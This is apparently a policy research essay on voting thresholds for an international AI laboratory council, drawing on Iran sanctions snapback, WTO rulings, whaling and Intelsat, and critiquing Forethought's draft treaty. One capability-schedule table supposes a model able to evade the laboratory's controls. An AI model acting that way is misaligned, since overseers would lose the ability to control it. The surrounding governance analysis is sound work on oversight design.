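France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the relief by six months, but this failed by the same vote (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

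These votes are a real example of what the relabelling test is designed to detect. Suppose the motion on 19 September had been "restore the sanctions" and no member had changed its view. The nine opponents of relief would have provided the nine votes needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed the motion, which would have kept the sanctions off. The drafters chose the wording ten years earlier, and all 15 members at the time voted for it.

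The power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. After that date, new sanctions would have needed the consent of Russia and China, so the three European states had to act or lose their strongest means of pressure. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. The British representative told the council that Iran had not done so. A stop power with an end date gives its holders a reason to use it before it expires, even if they would prefer to keep talking. An AI charter should therefore not let a low stop threshold expire while the activity it covers can continue.

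A 30-day wait suits sanctions better than a training run, which might do serious harm in that time. A laboratory could instead pause the run as soon as one state complained and resume it only if seven states voted to do so. Resolution 2231 also contains two details worth copying. The complaining state can withdraw its notification if the parties resolve the problem within the 30 days, and restored sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that complied with the resolution when they were signed. A charter could likewise specify which existing users of a model, such as hospitals, keep their access during a halt and for how long.

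The same resolution has a rule with the opposite default. When a commission of the agreement's parties recommended letting Iran buy certain nuclear-related goods, the purchase was approved unless the Security Council passed a resolution rejecting it within five working days. One permanent member could therefore protect a purchase by vetoing the rejection. The negotiators chose the default to suit each decision, so a purchase that had passed review went ahead by default, but the general sanctions relief ended if a party complained and the council could not agree to continue it.

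The resolution was less clear about who could complain. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Sievers and Daws describe an early dispute about whether it still counted as a participant. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, and most of the council refused to recognise the attempt. An AI charter should state whether a member that has left, or stopped paying, can still call for a halt.

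### Why nobody monitors the restored sanctions

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. After the second vote, the Russian representative told the council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Both countries dispute the three European states' right to start the process and argue that all UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the council's work.

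The disagreement matters because sanctions need people to run them. A committee of council members keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies, and a panel of experts looks for violations. The snapback rule restored both in principle, but the drafters had reversed only the vote on the sanctions themselves, and nearly every later step still needs Russia and China to agree.

The committee decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. In April 2026, according to Security Council Report, Russia and China apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the experts whom the Secretariat had proposed for the panel. The committee also had no chair, because the council could not agree on who should lead its committees. The panel had never had any members by the time its mandate came up for renewal in September. Eleven council members voted to renew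 it, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, as the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep* (2026).

| Date | Motion | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the relief for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
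| 12 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the committee's work | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold another such meeting | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The last three votes have the same numbers but different results, because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. The majority could therefore discuss the sanctions but not appoint anyone to monitor them.

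Supporters of the sanctions have looked for ways around the council. After a Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of states including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States set up their own monitoring team. The Associated Press mentioned this as a possible model for Iran. Two weeks after the Iran veto, the United States began pushing for a new multinational monitoring body (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Liberia had suggested temporary reporting by the UN Secretariat. A separate team can collect evidence, but governments that reject the sanctions may also reject its findings.

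It is unclear whether the restored sanctions made Iran's programme safer. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, before the sanctions returned. War broke out again in 2026. Nobody can separate the effect of the voting rule from the effects of these other events.

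The case shows how a reversed default can fail after it has worked as intended. A charter might let three of nine states halt a run but require seven votes to appoint the evaluators, approve their budget or publish their report. Three other states could then block the evaluation while the halt stayed in force. A drafter can avoid this by applying the reversed default to every step that must follow a halt. Evaluators could stay in office until the council chose successors, last year's budget could continue until the council replaced it, and reports could go to all members without a vote.

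The test-ban treaty already applies this principle to routine monitoring. Its stations record seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles, and every member has access to the data, so the Executive Council has to vote only on inspections, which are more intrusive.

### Trade rulings and tariffs that stand unless members reject them

Before the World Trade Organization (WTO) was created in 1995, an expert panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member country accepted it, so the losing country could block the ruling. Under the WTO's agreement on settling disputes, a ruling now takes effect unless all members present agree to reject it, a procedure known as reverse consensus. Adoption is almost automatic because the winning country would have to agree to the rejection.

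However, the WTO's members kept ordinary consensus for choosing the judges of its Appellate Body. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their authority. An appeal needs three judges, and by 11 December 2019 only one was left. One member had in effect restored the veto that every losing country used to have, because a ruling can't take effect until any appeal is over and the losing country can therefore block it by appealing.

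Reverse consensus may also have contributed to the problem. Members could no longer reject a ruling they considered wrong unless every member agreed, so blocking appointments was one of the few ways left to protest. A charter that makes evaluators' decisions very hard to overturn should give members another way to challenge them, such as a review by a second team. Otherwise a dissatisfied state may target the evaluators themselves.

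In 2020 the European Union, China and other members of the World Trade Organization agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. Supporters of the original system rebuilt part of it outside the blocked institution, as with the monitoring team for North Korea. The arrangement binds only the countries that joined.

Reverse consensus is also used outside the WTO. Sievers and Daws describe how some of the Security Council's sanctions committees have occasionally treated a decision as adopted unless everyone rejected it, although the practice is not widespread.

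The European Union uses a less extreme version for tariffs. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that foreign subsidies harm European producers, it can propose a lasting import duty. The duty goes ahead unless a qualified majority of member states votes against it. When all 27 states vote, a qualified majority is at least 15 states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

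On 4 October 2024 EU member states voted on duties on electric cars made in China. Ten voted in favour, five voted against and 12 abstained. The supporters had about 46% of the EU's population and the opponents, which included Germany, about 23%. Neither side was close to a qualified majority, so the default applied and the duties took effect at the end of October, at rates from 7.8% to 35.3% on top of the existing 10% tariff. The same votes would have defeated the duties if approval had required a qualified majority.

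The 12 abstaining governments did not have to support the duties openly, which may have mattered to those that feared Chinese retaliation. Members of an AI council could have a similar fear if they had to restrict a model made by a powerful member's leading company, and they might tolerate a restriction that they wouldn't vote for. A reversed vote lets such a restriction take effect, but it also means that few members need to actively support it. The Commission decided what car duties to propose, and they took effect even though 17 of the 27 governments did not vote for them.

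The duties lapse after five years unless a review finds that they are still needed. Combining a reversed vote with an expiry date is useful for a drafter because the vote lets a restriction begin quickly. The expiry date then prevents a proposal with ten supporters out of 27 from becoming permanent because nobody acts to end it.

### Seabed mining plans that experts recommend

A reversed vote can favour risk as well as caution. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its members set it up to prevent conflict over an industry that did not yet exist, so it is a closer parallel to an AI laboratory than most organisations are. Forethought notes that the United States did not join, apparently because the Authority's members would not agree to weighted voting.

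A company or state that wants to explore or mine the seabed submits a plan of work to the International Seabed Authority's expert Legal and Technical Commission. If the commission recommends the plan, it goes to a council of 36 states. Under a 1994 agreement, the council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of four chambers. If the council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

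The chambers make rejection much harder than a two-thirds requirement alone would. Three of them, representing major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters, have only four members each. Two members can prevent a majority in a chamber of four, so 34 of the 36 states could vote to reject a mining plan and still fail if the other two belonged to the same small chamber.

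The council can still approve a plan without the experts' recommendation, but only with two thirds of the votes and no majority against it in any chamber. The recommendation therefore moves the burden of winning votes from those who want to mine to those who object. This may be sensible when the experts are independent and the evidence is good, but it also makes control of the expert body very valuable.

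Suppose the two-thirds part of this rule applied to the nine states, whose preferred limits run from 1 to 9. The limit is 3, and a technical committee recommends loosening it to 8. The five most cautious states prefer limits closer to 3, and the other four prefer limits closer to 8. Rejecting the recommendation takes six votes, so the looser limit takes effect although most states oppose it. If loosening took seven votes and tightening took three, the recommendation would have failed with only four votes in favour. The test-ban treaty's inspectors have a similar privilege, but only when they recommend ending an inspection early. A laboratory's charter can give experts' recommendations extra force when they call for more caution and require the usual vote when they call for less.

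The rule has not yet had its most important test, a decision on commercial mining. By the end of 2025 the Authority had approved plans only for exploration, and its members had not finished the regulations for mining. In 2021 the island state of Nauru had invoked a clause that gave them two years to complete the rules, and they missed the deadline in July 2023. Under the 1994 agreement, the council must still consider an application for mining after a missed deadline and may approve it provisionally, so delay does not clearly favour either side.

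In the meantime, some of the activity moved elsewhere. In April 2025 the Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied for a permit under American law. The United States doesn't belong to the Authority, so a vote in the Authority's council cannot stop it from issuing one.

### A moratorium that is hard to impose and hard to lift

The International Whaling Commission requires the same majority to allow commercial whaling as to ban it, so either outcome can become locked in. Under its 1946 convention, most decisions need a simple majority of votes cast, but changing the binding rules on whaling takes three quarters. If between a quarter and three quarters of votes favour allowing commercial whaling, the existing rules stay in place.

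On 23 July 1982 the members voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The motion needed 24 votes and passed by 25 to seven, with five abstentions. The members also agreed to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits then, but set no expiry date. The ban therefore continued whatever the assessment found, unless three quarters voted to change it.

Support for commercial whaling later grew, but it came nowhere near the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban. In 2006 the members adopted, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, since lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In September 2018 Japan proposed allowing commercial whaling to resume. The proposal received 27 votes, with 41 against, and needed 51 to pass.

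| Year | Question | For | Against | Votes needed to change the binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catches to zero | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2006 | Declare the moratorium no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018 | Allow a return to commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |

Under a simple-majority rule, the ban might have ended in 2006 and returned a few years later. Whales reproduce slowly, so a few years of heavy hunting could have done lasting damage, and the high threshold for lifting the ban protected them from a temporary majority. But the same threshold would have protected whaling if two of the votes for the 1982 motion had gone against it instead. Under an AI charter that required seven of nine votes for every change, the outcome would depend just as much on which side happened to win first.

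If the zero catch limits had expired in 1990 with nothing to replace them, whalers might have faced no limits at all. A drafter who adds an expiry date to a ban therefore has to specify a safe rule to replace it.

The Commission's history also shows that open membership can undermine a voting threshold, because recruiting new voters can be easier than persuading existing ones. Any state can join the whaling convention by sending a notification, even if it has never hunted whales or has no coast, and both supporters and opponents of whaling encouraged sympathetic states to join. Admitting a tenth or eleventh state to an AI council should therefore take at least as many votes as the decisions whose outcome the new member could change.

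### How states escape a decision they cannot reverse

Under the whaling convention, a state that objects to a rule change within a set period is not bound by it, so governments can avoid rules they voted against. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway kept its own and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 without having to leave the organisation or win a vote.

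Iceland had not objected in time. It left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, which gave it much the same freedom as Norway. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, three months after losing the vote. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

The moratorium survived these exits. Most members stayed, and the three countries catch far fewer whales than the industry did before 1986, though weak demand for whale meat is probably part of the reason. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had defended its whaling as research permitted by the convention, and limited itself to waters near its own coast. The locked decision therefore no longer bound the states that cared most about whaling, but it continued to restrain the industry as a whole.

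The same pattern would be less reassuring for AI. A country that leaves the whaling convention can catch a limited number of whales, and the harm falls mostly on those near its coast, but one that leaves an AI agreement may need only one successful training run to endanger everyone. A state's temptation to leave also depends on what it can do alone. New Zealand would gain little by leaving the council of nine to train a frontier model, but the United States could take most of the relevant companies with it.

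A drafter can respond by making exit slower, less profitable or less necessary. The test-ban treaty imposes a mild delay. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must explain those events and give six months' notice. Six months might be long enough to plan and finish a large training run, so the charter of an AI agreement would have to keep the limits on computation in force throughout the notice period, and preferably keep the shared chips and model weights out of the departing state's control.

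States have less reason to leave the council if they can realistically reverse a halt. With a restart threshold of seven, six states that want to resume training need to win over only one more. With a threshold of nine, they need all three of the others. A higher restart threshold may prevent some dangerous runs inside the council but push others outside it, where the council's evaluators can't see them.

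Letting states object and stay, as Norway did, keeps them in the organisation but exempts them from the rule. Such exemptions would defeat the purpose of a halt on frontier training. They could work for smaller matters, such as whether a member's own ministries use a model that the council considers safe.

Russia and China responded differently to the Iran sanctions. They kept their seats, denied that the decision was valid and used their remaining votes to obstruct it. A state whose consent the organisation still needs may find this more attractive than leaving. A charter can make such denials harder by naming someone to certify the result. In an AI council, an independent officer could record that a complaint had arrived, that the time for a vote had passed and that the run must stop. A state might still refuse to comply, but it would find it harder to argue that the vote was unclear.

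### The rules side by side

The table gives the votes needed for each decision and the default when neither side has enough. For inspections, "approve" means starting the inspection, and for Iran it means continuing the sanctions relief.

| Decision | Votes to approve | Votes to stop or reject | If neither side has enough votes | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection | None, after one state's request | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead | No requests by the end of 2025 |
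| Nuclear test inspection | 30 of 51 | 26 of 51 once it has begun | It doesn't start, but continues if already under way | The treaty is not in force |
| Relief from Iran sanctions, after a complaint | 9 of 15 and no veto | One veto, or 7 of 15 withholding support | The sanctions return | Returned in 2025, but Russia and China dispute this and block monitoring |
| WTO ruling | None | All members present | The ruling takes effect | Largely automatic until appeals stalled in 2019 |
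| EU duty on subsidised imports | None, after the Commission's proposal | 15 of 27 with 65% of the population | The duty takes effect | Duties on Chinese electric cars since 2024, with ten states in favour |
| Seabed mining plan that experts recommend | None | Two thirds, with a majority in each chamber | The plan goes ahead | No commercial mining plan approved by the end of 2025 |
| Commercial whaling | Three quarters to allow it again | Three quarters to ban it | The last decision stands | Banned since 1986, with objections and exits |

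## Keeping the rule in force when capabilities change

Members that dislike a threshold can vote to change it or leave, as Japan did over whaling. An AI council would probably face both risks more often than most organisations, because a new model can, within months, change what each state stands to gain or lose. A drafter should check whether members would keep the thresholds they agreed to, now and after a jump in model capabilities.

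### Rules that members would vote to keep

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) asked which voting rules last when members can vote under the current rule to replace it. They call a threshold of *s* votes self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least *s* members prefer to it.

Suppose the council of nine uses the same threshold for starting runs and for changing that threshold. The states' preferred thresholds are 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and each state likes the threshold less the further it moves from that state's preference in either direction.

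| Current threshold | Members who want it lower | Members who want it higher | Votes needed to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Replaced by 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Kept |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Kept |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Replaced by 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Replaced by 8 |

Thresholds of 6 and 7 are both self-stable, so the founders' first choice can last even if most members come to regret it. A council that starts at 7 stays there, although six of its nine members would prefer 6.

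Suppose a new model is far more capable than anyone expected, and the three states that preferred a threshold of 6 now prefer 8. By the earlier calculation based on members' interests, each of them used to consider an unwanted run at most twice as bad as a missed one and now considers it at least 3.5 times as bad. Six states now want a threshold above 6, which is just enough to change it, and they replace it with 7.

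The same jump could instead lead those three states to prefer a threshold of 5, if they feared that a rival was about to overtake the council. Six states would then want a threshold below 6 and could make the change just when the council most needed restraint.

### Where the preferred thresholds come from

In Barberà and Jackson's model, members choose the rule before they know which proposals will come up. Each member knows only how likely it is to favour a change. Members that are more likely than the others to favour change want lower thresholds. Nine equally cautious states would all choose simple majority, however cautious they were, because each would expect to be on the larger side more often than the smaller.

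In this model, a jump in capability that made every state equally reluctant would therefore leave the rule unchanged, while one that divided them could overturn it. In one of the paper's examples, four voters almost never favour change and six almost always do. The four want a threshold of 8 and the six want 4. Simple majority is not self-stable, because the six can vote to lower the threshold. Only 7 and 8 are self-stable. Some groups have no self-stable rule. In another example, with five voters, every possible threshold loses to some other.

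The result for equally cautious states assumes that an unwanted change is as bad as a missed one. If a new model convinced all nine states that an unwanted run would be a catastrophe, their preferred thresholds would rise together and they would easily agree on an amendment. The rule is harder to draft for a jump in capabilities that some governments see as a danger and others as an opportunity.

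### A separate threshold for amendments

If amendments required seven votes while ordinary decisions still required six, the threshold would stay at six after either shift in opinion, because each change would have only six supporters. According to Forethought's overview, amendments require two thirds of the votes at the World Health Organization and three quarters at the World Trade Organization. In the council of nine, two thirds is six votes and three quarters rounds up to seven, so only the World Trade Organization's share would be high enough.

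Barberà and Jackson prove that using a simple majority for decisions and unanimity for amendments is self-stable for any group in their model. Whatever the members' leanings, at least one will not want a higher decision threshold and at least one will not want a lower one. If the number of members is odd, amendments can instead require all but one vote, so a council of nine could use five votes for decisions and eight for amendments.

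If the threshold for amending a rule is lower than the threshold for decisions under it, members can get around the rule by amending it first. California needed only a simple majority to lower its threshold for approving school bonds from two thirds to 55%. The change passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would have been too few to approve a bond under either threshold. If an AI charter required seven votes to start a run and six to amend the charter, six states could lower the start threshold to six and then start the run.

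Matching the two thresholds closes this gap but doesn't fully protect a stop threshold. Suppose starting a run and amending the charter both take seven votes, and stopping a run takes three. Seven states that support a run could raise the stop threshold from three to seven. If four of them changed their minds after an accident, they and the two original opponents would have only six votes and could not stop the run. Raising a stop threshold should therefore take eight or nine votes. Changing the amendment rule should take as many, because otherwise seven members could weaken that rule first and then raise the stop threshold.

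### What it costs to keep the wrong rule

A hard-to-amend charter also makes the founders' mistakes hard to correct. In the earlier model, where members judge safety correctly 70% of the time, the best threshold is six votes if approving an unsafe AI model does ten times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. If the ratio rises to 100, the best threshold is eight, and a charter that fixed it at six would be too permissive.

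Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, and the council cannot amend its rule after the ratio changes. The last two columns give the average result of each vote, in multiples of the gain from one safe model.

| What changes | Threshold the council is stuck with | Best threshold | Result with the old rule | Result with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ratio rises from 10 to 100 | 6 | 8 | −0.90 | 0.08 |
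| Harm ratio falls from 100 to 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

A start threshold stuck too low causes about seven times as much loss as one stuck too high, which is a reason to make tightening the rule easier than loosening it. Suppose raising the start threshold took five votes and lowering it took seven. The nine states would then move from 6 to 7 if three of them became more cautious, but would stay at 6 if three became more eager. Tightening a stop threshold means lowering it, so lowering it should be easier than raising it.

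The drawback is that the threshold is easier to raise than to lower. If the three cautious states later returned to their old views, six of the nine states would want to restore the threshold of 6 but would be one vote short. This asymmetry suits a council whose members think the dangers will grow faster than their defences. If they expect the opposite, they could have the higher threshold expire after two years unless a majority renewed it.

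### Why voters choose supermajorities for later decisions

Founders may want high thresholds even without a catastrophe in mind. *Voting on majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2004) models reforms that cost money first and bring benefits later. In the model, older voters support fewer reforms, either because they have less time to enjoy the benefits or because they are wealthier and pay more of the taxes. When people vote on the majority that future reforms will need, they choose a supermajority. They expect to be older and more cautious by then, so they want a rule that gives cautious voters more weight.

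States don't age in this way, but a government may also expect to have more to lose later. Once its hospitals and power grid depend on a model, it may oppose replacements that it would welcome today. It would then favour a higher start threshold for later votes than for the first one. This caution protects existing arrangements whether or not they are safe, so it gives no reason to raise the stop threshold too.

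### When an outvoted state has reason to comply

An amendment threshold matters only to states that obey the charter. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by Maggi and Morelli, models when a state that loses a vote will comply with the result. It assumes that a joint action works only if every member takes part. A halt to frontier training fits this assumption well, since one state that keeps training can defeat the halt.

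Let *G* be what an outvoted state saves by ignoring one decision, *U* the average benefit it gets from each vote while cooperation lasts, and *δ* the weight it gives to the next vote compared with the present one. If defying the group ends cooperation for that state, it complies when

*G* ≤ *δU*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose *U* is 5 and *δ* is 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth 45, so a state complies with a halt even if ignoring it would save 30. If *δ* falls to 0.8, perhaps because the government expects to lose office, future cooperation is worth only 20 and the same state keeps training.

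When the condition fails, no intermediate threshold helps. Raising the threshold from six votes to seven means a state is outvoted less often, but it does not change what the state gains by defying the others when it is. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best workable rule is either the one that would be ideal with full enforcement or unanimity, which needs no enforcement because nobody is outvoted. Requiring unanimity for a halt would let a single state keep a run going. To improve compliance, a drafter has to change what states gain and lose by complying.

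Paying the outvoted states can help, but only to a point, because a state may also refuse to pay. Cooperation is easier to sustain among states that usually agree, since they gain more from membership. Higher stakes make defiance more tempting, so in the model an organisation may have to require unanimity on sensitive matters while deciding technical ones by majority vote.

The model also predicts that organisations move from unanimity to majority rule as they grow and never move back, but it assumes that the stakes stay the same. If each generation of AI models raises the stakes, a council could lose the ability to enforce majority decisions that its members used to obey.

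### What a capability lead does to the value of leaving

The formula assumes that a state gets nothing after cooperation ends. A state whose own companies lead the field would get something. If it could earn *V* per period alone, it would lose only *U* − *V* by leaving, and the condition becomes

*G* ≤ *δ*(*U* − *V*)/(1 − *δ*).

With *U* at 5 and *δ* at 0.9, raising *V* from 0 to 2 cuts the value of staying from 45 to 27. The state that would save 30 by ignoring a halt would no longer comply. A lead may also lower *δ*, because a government that expects its next model to make partners unnecessary has less reason to care about future votes.

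Maggi and Morelli did not work out the case of unequal members, but they expect that an organisation may have to give a veto to the members with the least to lose from a break-up. In a later model, from *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), the best self-enforcing arrangement amounts to a set of voting weights. For some parameter values, these weights resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

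In a joint laboratory, the leading state can hold a veto over new runs at little risk to safety. But it would most want to ignore a decision to halt, and a veto over halts would remove the protection the other states joined for. It is better to reduce what the leading state could do alone than to give it that veto.

If the council itself holds the lead, states have a reason to stay, because leaving means giving up access to the best model. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. But with half the computers on American soil, the United States could keep part of that lead if it left. The other founders could then refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, but the chips already installed would keep working, so the harm would build slowly. It would come too late if a six-month lead were enough to build a decisive model.

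### Intelsat's interim rules

The United States, the dominant member of Intelsat, accepted limits on its power and later agreed to tighter ones. Intelsat began in 1964 with temporary rules under which the votes of its 19 original participants matched their shares of the cost. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required the governing committee to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough, and the United States could supply it alone. But 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share. This was initially 73.5% of all votes, so the United States could block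 any of these decisions but needed partners to pass one.

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, and all the other participants were European, so the United States needed some European support to reach 12.5 points. Sixty days after a proposal, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about the first satellites and basic global coverage. The United States could then go ahead with its three non-European partners even if every European member refused, so European governments could only delay these decisions.

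A voting threshold that falls over time favours whoever wants to act, so it would be a poor rule for deploying an AI model, but it could be useful for halting a run. For example, a charter might require three votes to stop a run at first, but only two if a serious warning remained unexplained after a week.

The agreement admitted new members by shrinking everyone's share, but capped the newcomers' combined original share at 17%. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6%, still a majority. The thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 points stayed fixed as the shares shrank, so Canada, Australia and Japan would no longer have been enough by themselves once others joined.

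### How the members replaced them

The founders set a timetable for replacing the interim rules. The committee had to send governments a report representing all shades of opinion within a year of the system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties aimed to bring permanent terms into force by 1 January 1970. The interim text, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, also required the new terms to protect existing investments and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

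The United States circulated a paper on INTELSAT's permanent arrangements in October 1967 (*Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*). The conference on those arrangements opened in Washington in February 1969 and gave one committee the questions of structure and voting (INTELSAT, *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Another committee considered replacing the fixed investment shares with shares based on use, so that a member with 3% of the investment and 4% of the traffic would buy another 1% of the investment (INTELSAT, *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969).

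Governments signed the permanent agreement in August 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. It needed acceptance by two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the shares, so the United States could veto it. The interim rules stayed in force until the permanent agreement took effect, so the United States kept its majority during the delay.

The new terms, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), nevertheless reduced that power considerably. Shares now depended on use, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. If the board could not agree unanimously, it could pass a substantive decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all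 but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

A member with 40% of the vote could defeat a motion alone under the first test but needed three allies under the second. On a board of 20, the other 17 members could outvote it and two supporters. The agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority. The Communications Satellite Corporation, the American company that managed the system, would lose that role within six years.

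| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Forethought's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61% at first | At most 40% | 52% |
| Can it pass ordinary decisions alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it block major decisions alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

Intelsat is good evidence that members can renegotiate a rule that favours the strongest of them, but weaker evidence that they could do so with AI. Nobody expected communications satellites to let one country dominate the rest, and members that disliked the result could legally set up a separate system for international traffic. The permanent agreement required them to consult the assembly, but the assembly could only make recommendations. Under a ban on separate training runs, states would have no such legal alternative.

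### Forethought's deadline for permanent terms

Forethought copies the two-stage approach. Its draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with definitive terms due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

Like Intelsat's, this timetable gives members more experience before they settle the permanent rules. But Intelsat's started with a working satellite system, whereas this one starts with AGI, which might end one member's need for the others. In the five years after AGI, the leading state's *V* could rise so high that the state would have no reason to sign permanent terms that limited it. The weaker members will probably have more bargaining power before AGI than after it.

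The draft also leaves out what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continue, the United States can keep its 52% of the votes by voting against every replacement, since amendments need two thirds. If the terms lapse, the ban on separate training may lapse too, which would give the leading state another reason to delay.

The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include choosing the expert committee. If the members appointed it by ordinary vote, the United States could choose the people who start the five-year clock. A drafter could instead let any three founders request a finding, and have the clock start automatically if the experts did not reply within 90 days.

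### Review dates, capability schedules and entrenched clauses

A review date forces members to discuss a rule that some would rather leave alone. The charter should schedule reviews by event as well as by date, for example two years after signature or three months after a model passes a particular test. It also needs a carefully chosen fallback for a failed review, because whoever benefits from the fallback has a reason to stall. A fallback that raised the start threshold by one vote and lowered the stop threshold by one would give the states keenest on training a reason to negotiate, though cautious states might then stall.

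The members could avoid some amendments by tying the thresholds to what a model can do. The following schedule is illustrative.

| Most serious ability found in tests | Votes to start or continue | Votes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond existing public models | 5 | 5 |
| Substantial help with dangerous tasks | 6 | 4 |
| Automation of most AI research | 7 | 3 |
| Ability to evade the laboratory's controls | 8 | 2 |

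The start and stop thresholds in each row add up to ten, so they stay matched as the schedule tightens. States would also agree to the stricter rows before they knew whose model would trigger them. In the worked example, the threshold would rise from 6 to 7 automatically, even if a race had made some governments want to lower it to 5.

The disagreement may then be about the test instead of the threshold. If evaluators miss an ability, the council will use too low a row, so the stricter row should apply whenever results are missing or disputed. The measure can also become outdated. If better methods let a laboratory train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a limit of 10²⁷ operations should fall to 10²⁶. Forethought would let the organisation adjust its limit for this reason, but does not list that as a major decision, so the United States could raise the limit alone. Loosening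 a measure should take as many votes as loosening the threshold that depends on it.

A higher threshold may also change how members vote. Messner and Polborn modeled an irreversible decision that voters can postpone, and found that individual voters may become less cautious in the first vote under a supermajority rule. This may remove some of the protection gained by requiring an extra vote.

Entrenched clauses, which need unanimity or close to it to change, suit promises that members must be able to rely on after the balance of power has shifted. The right of three states to halt a run and the rule for amending that right are good candidates, but computation limits and other numbers that depend on technology are poor ones. Each entrenched clause leaves a dissatisfied state with fewer alternatives to leaving, and Intelsat's interim members could leave on three months' notice. Forethought's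 draft has no clause on leaving, so its founders would have to agree on the notice period, and on who keeps the chips and the weights, before any of them has a large enough lead to gain from leaving.

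## Checking published proposals against these steps

Six questions cover most of what can go wrong in a draft:

1. What happens if no vote passes?
2. What does it take to start a run or deploy a model?
3. What does it take to stop one?
4. Who can propose each of these motions?
5. Who can block them, including people without a vote?
6. How can members change the rule?

It helps to answer the second and third questions twice, once from the voting clauses and once by finding out who controls the computers. The six proposals compared here, dated 2023 to 2026, are research proposals rather than negotiated texts, so a missing clause may only mean that nobody has worked on it yet.

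### Forethought's votes and kill switches

Forethought's draft requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Besides deployment, weight release and treaty amendments, these include transferring intellectual property, excluding an applicant, judging whether a non-member is in good standing, and enforcing the rules. The list doesn't include starting or halting a run, so the United States could decide either alone.

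The United States could also use its own votes to approve runs outside the project, including those by American companies, because the list leaves such runs out too. A member may train above the compute limit if the organisation approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

The founders' kill switches could limit US control of the joint laboratory, but the proposal doesn't specify how many leaders must act together. If one leader is enough, New Zealand could stop a run that the other eight founders supported. If all nine must act, the switches can't guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists, which is their stated purpose.

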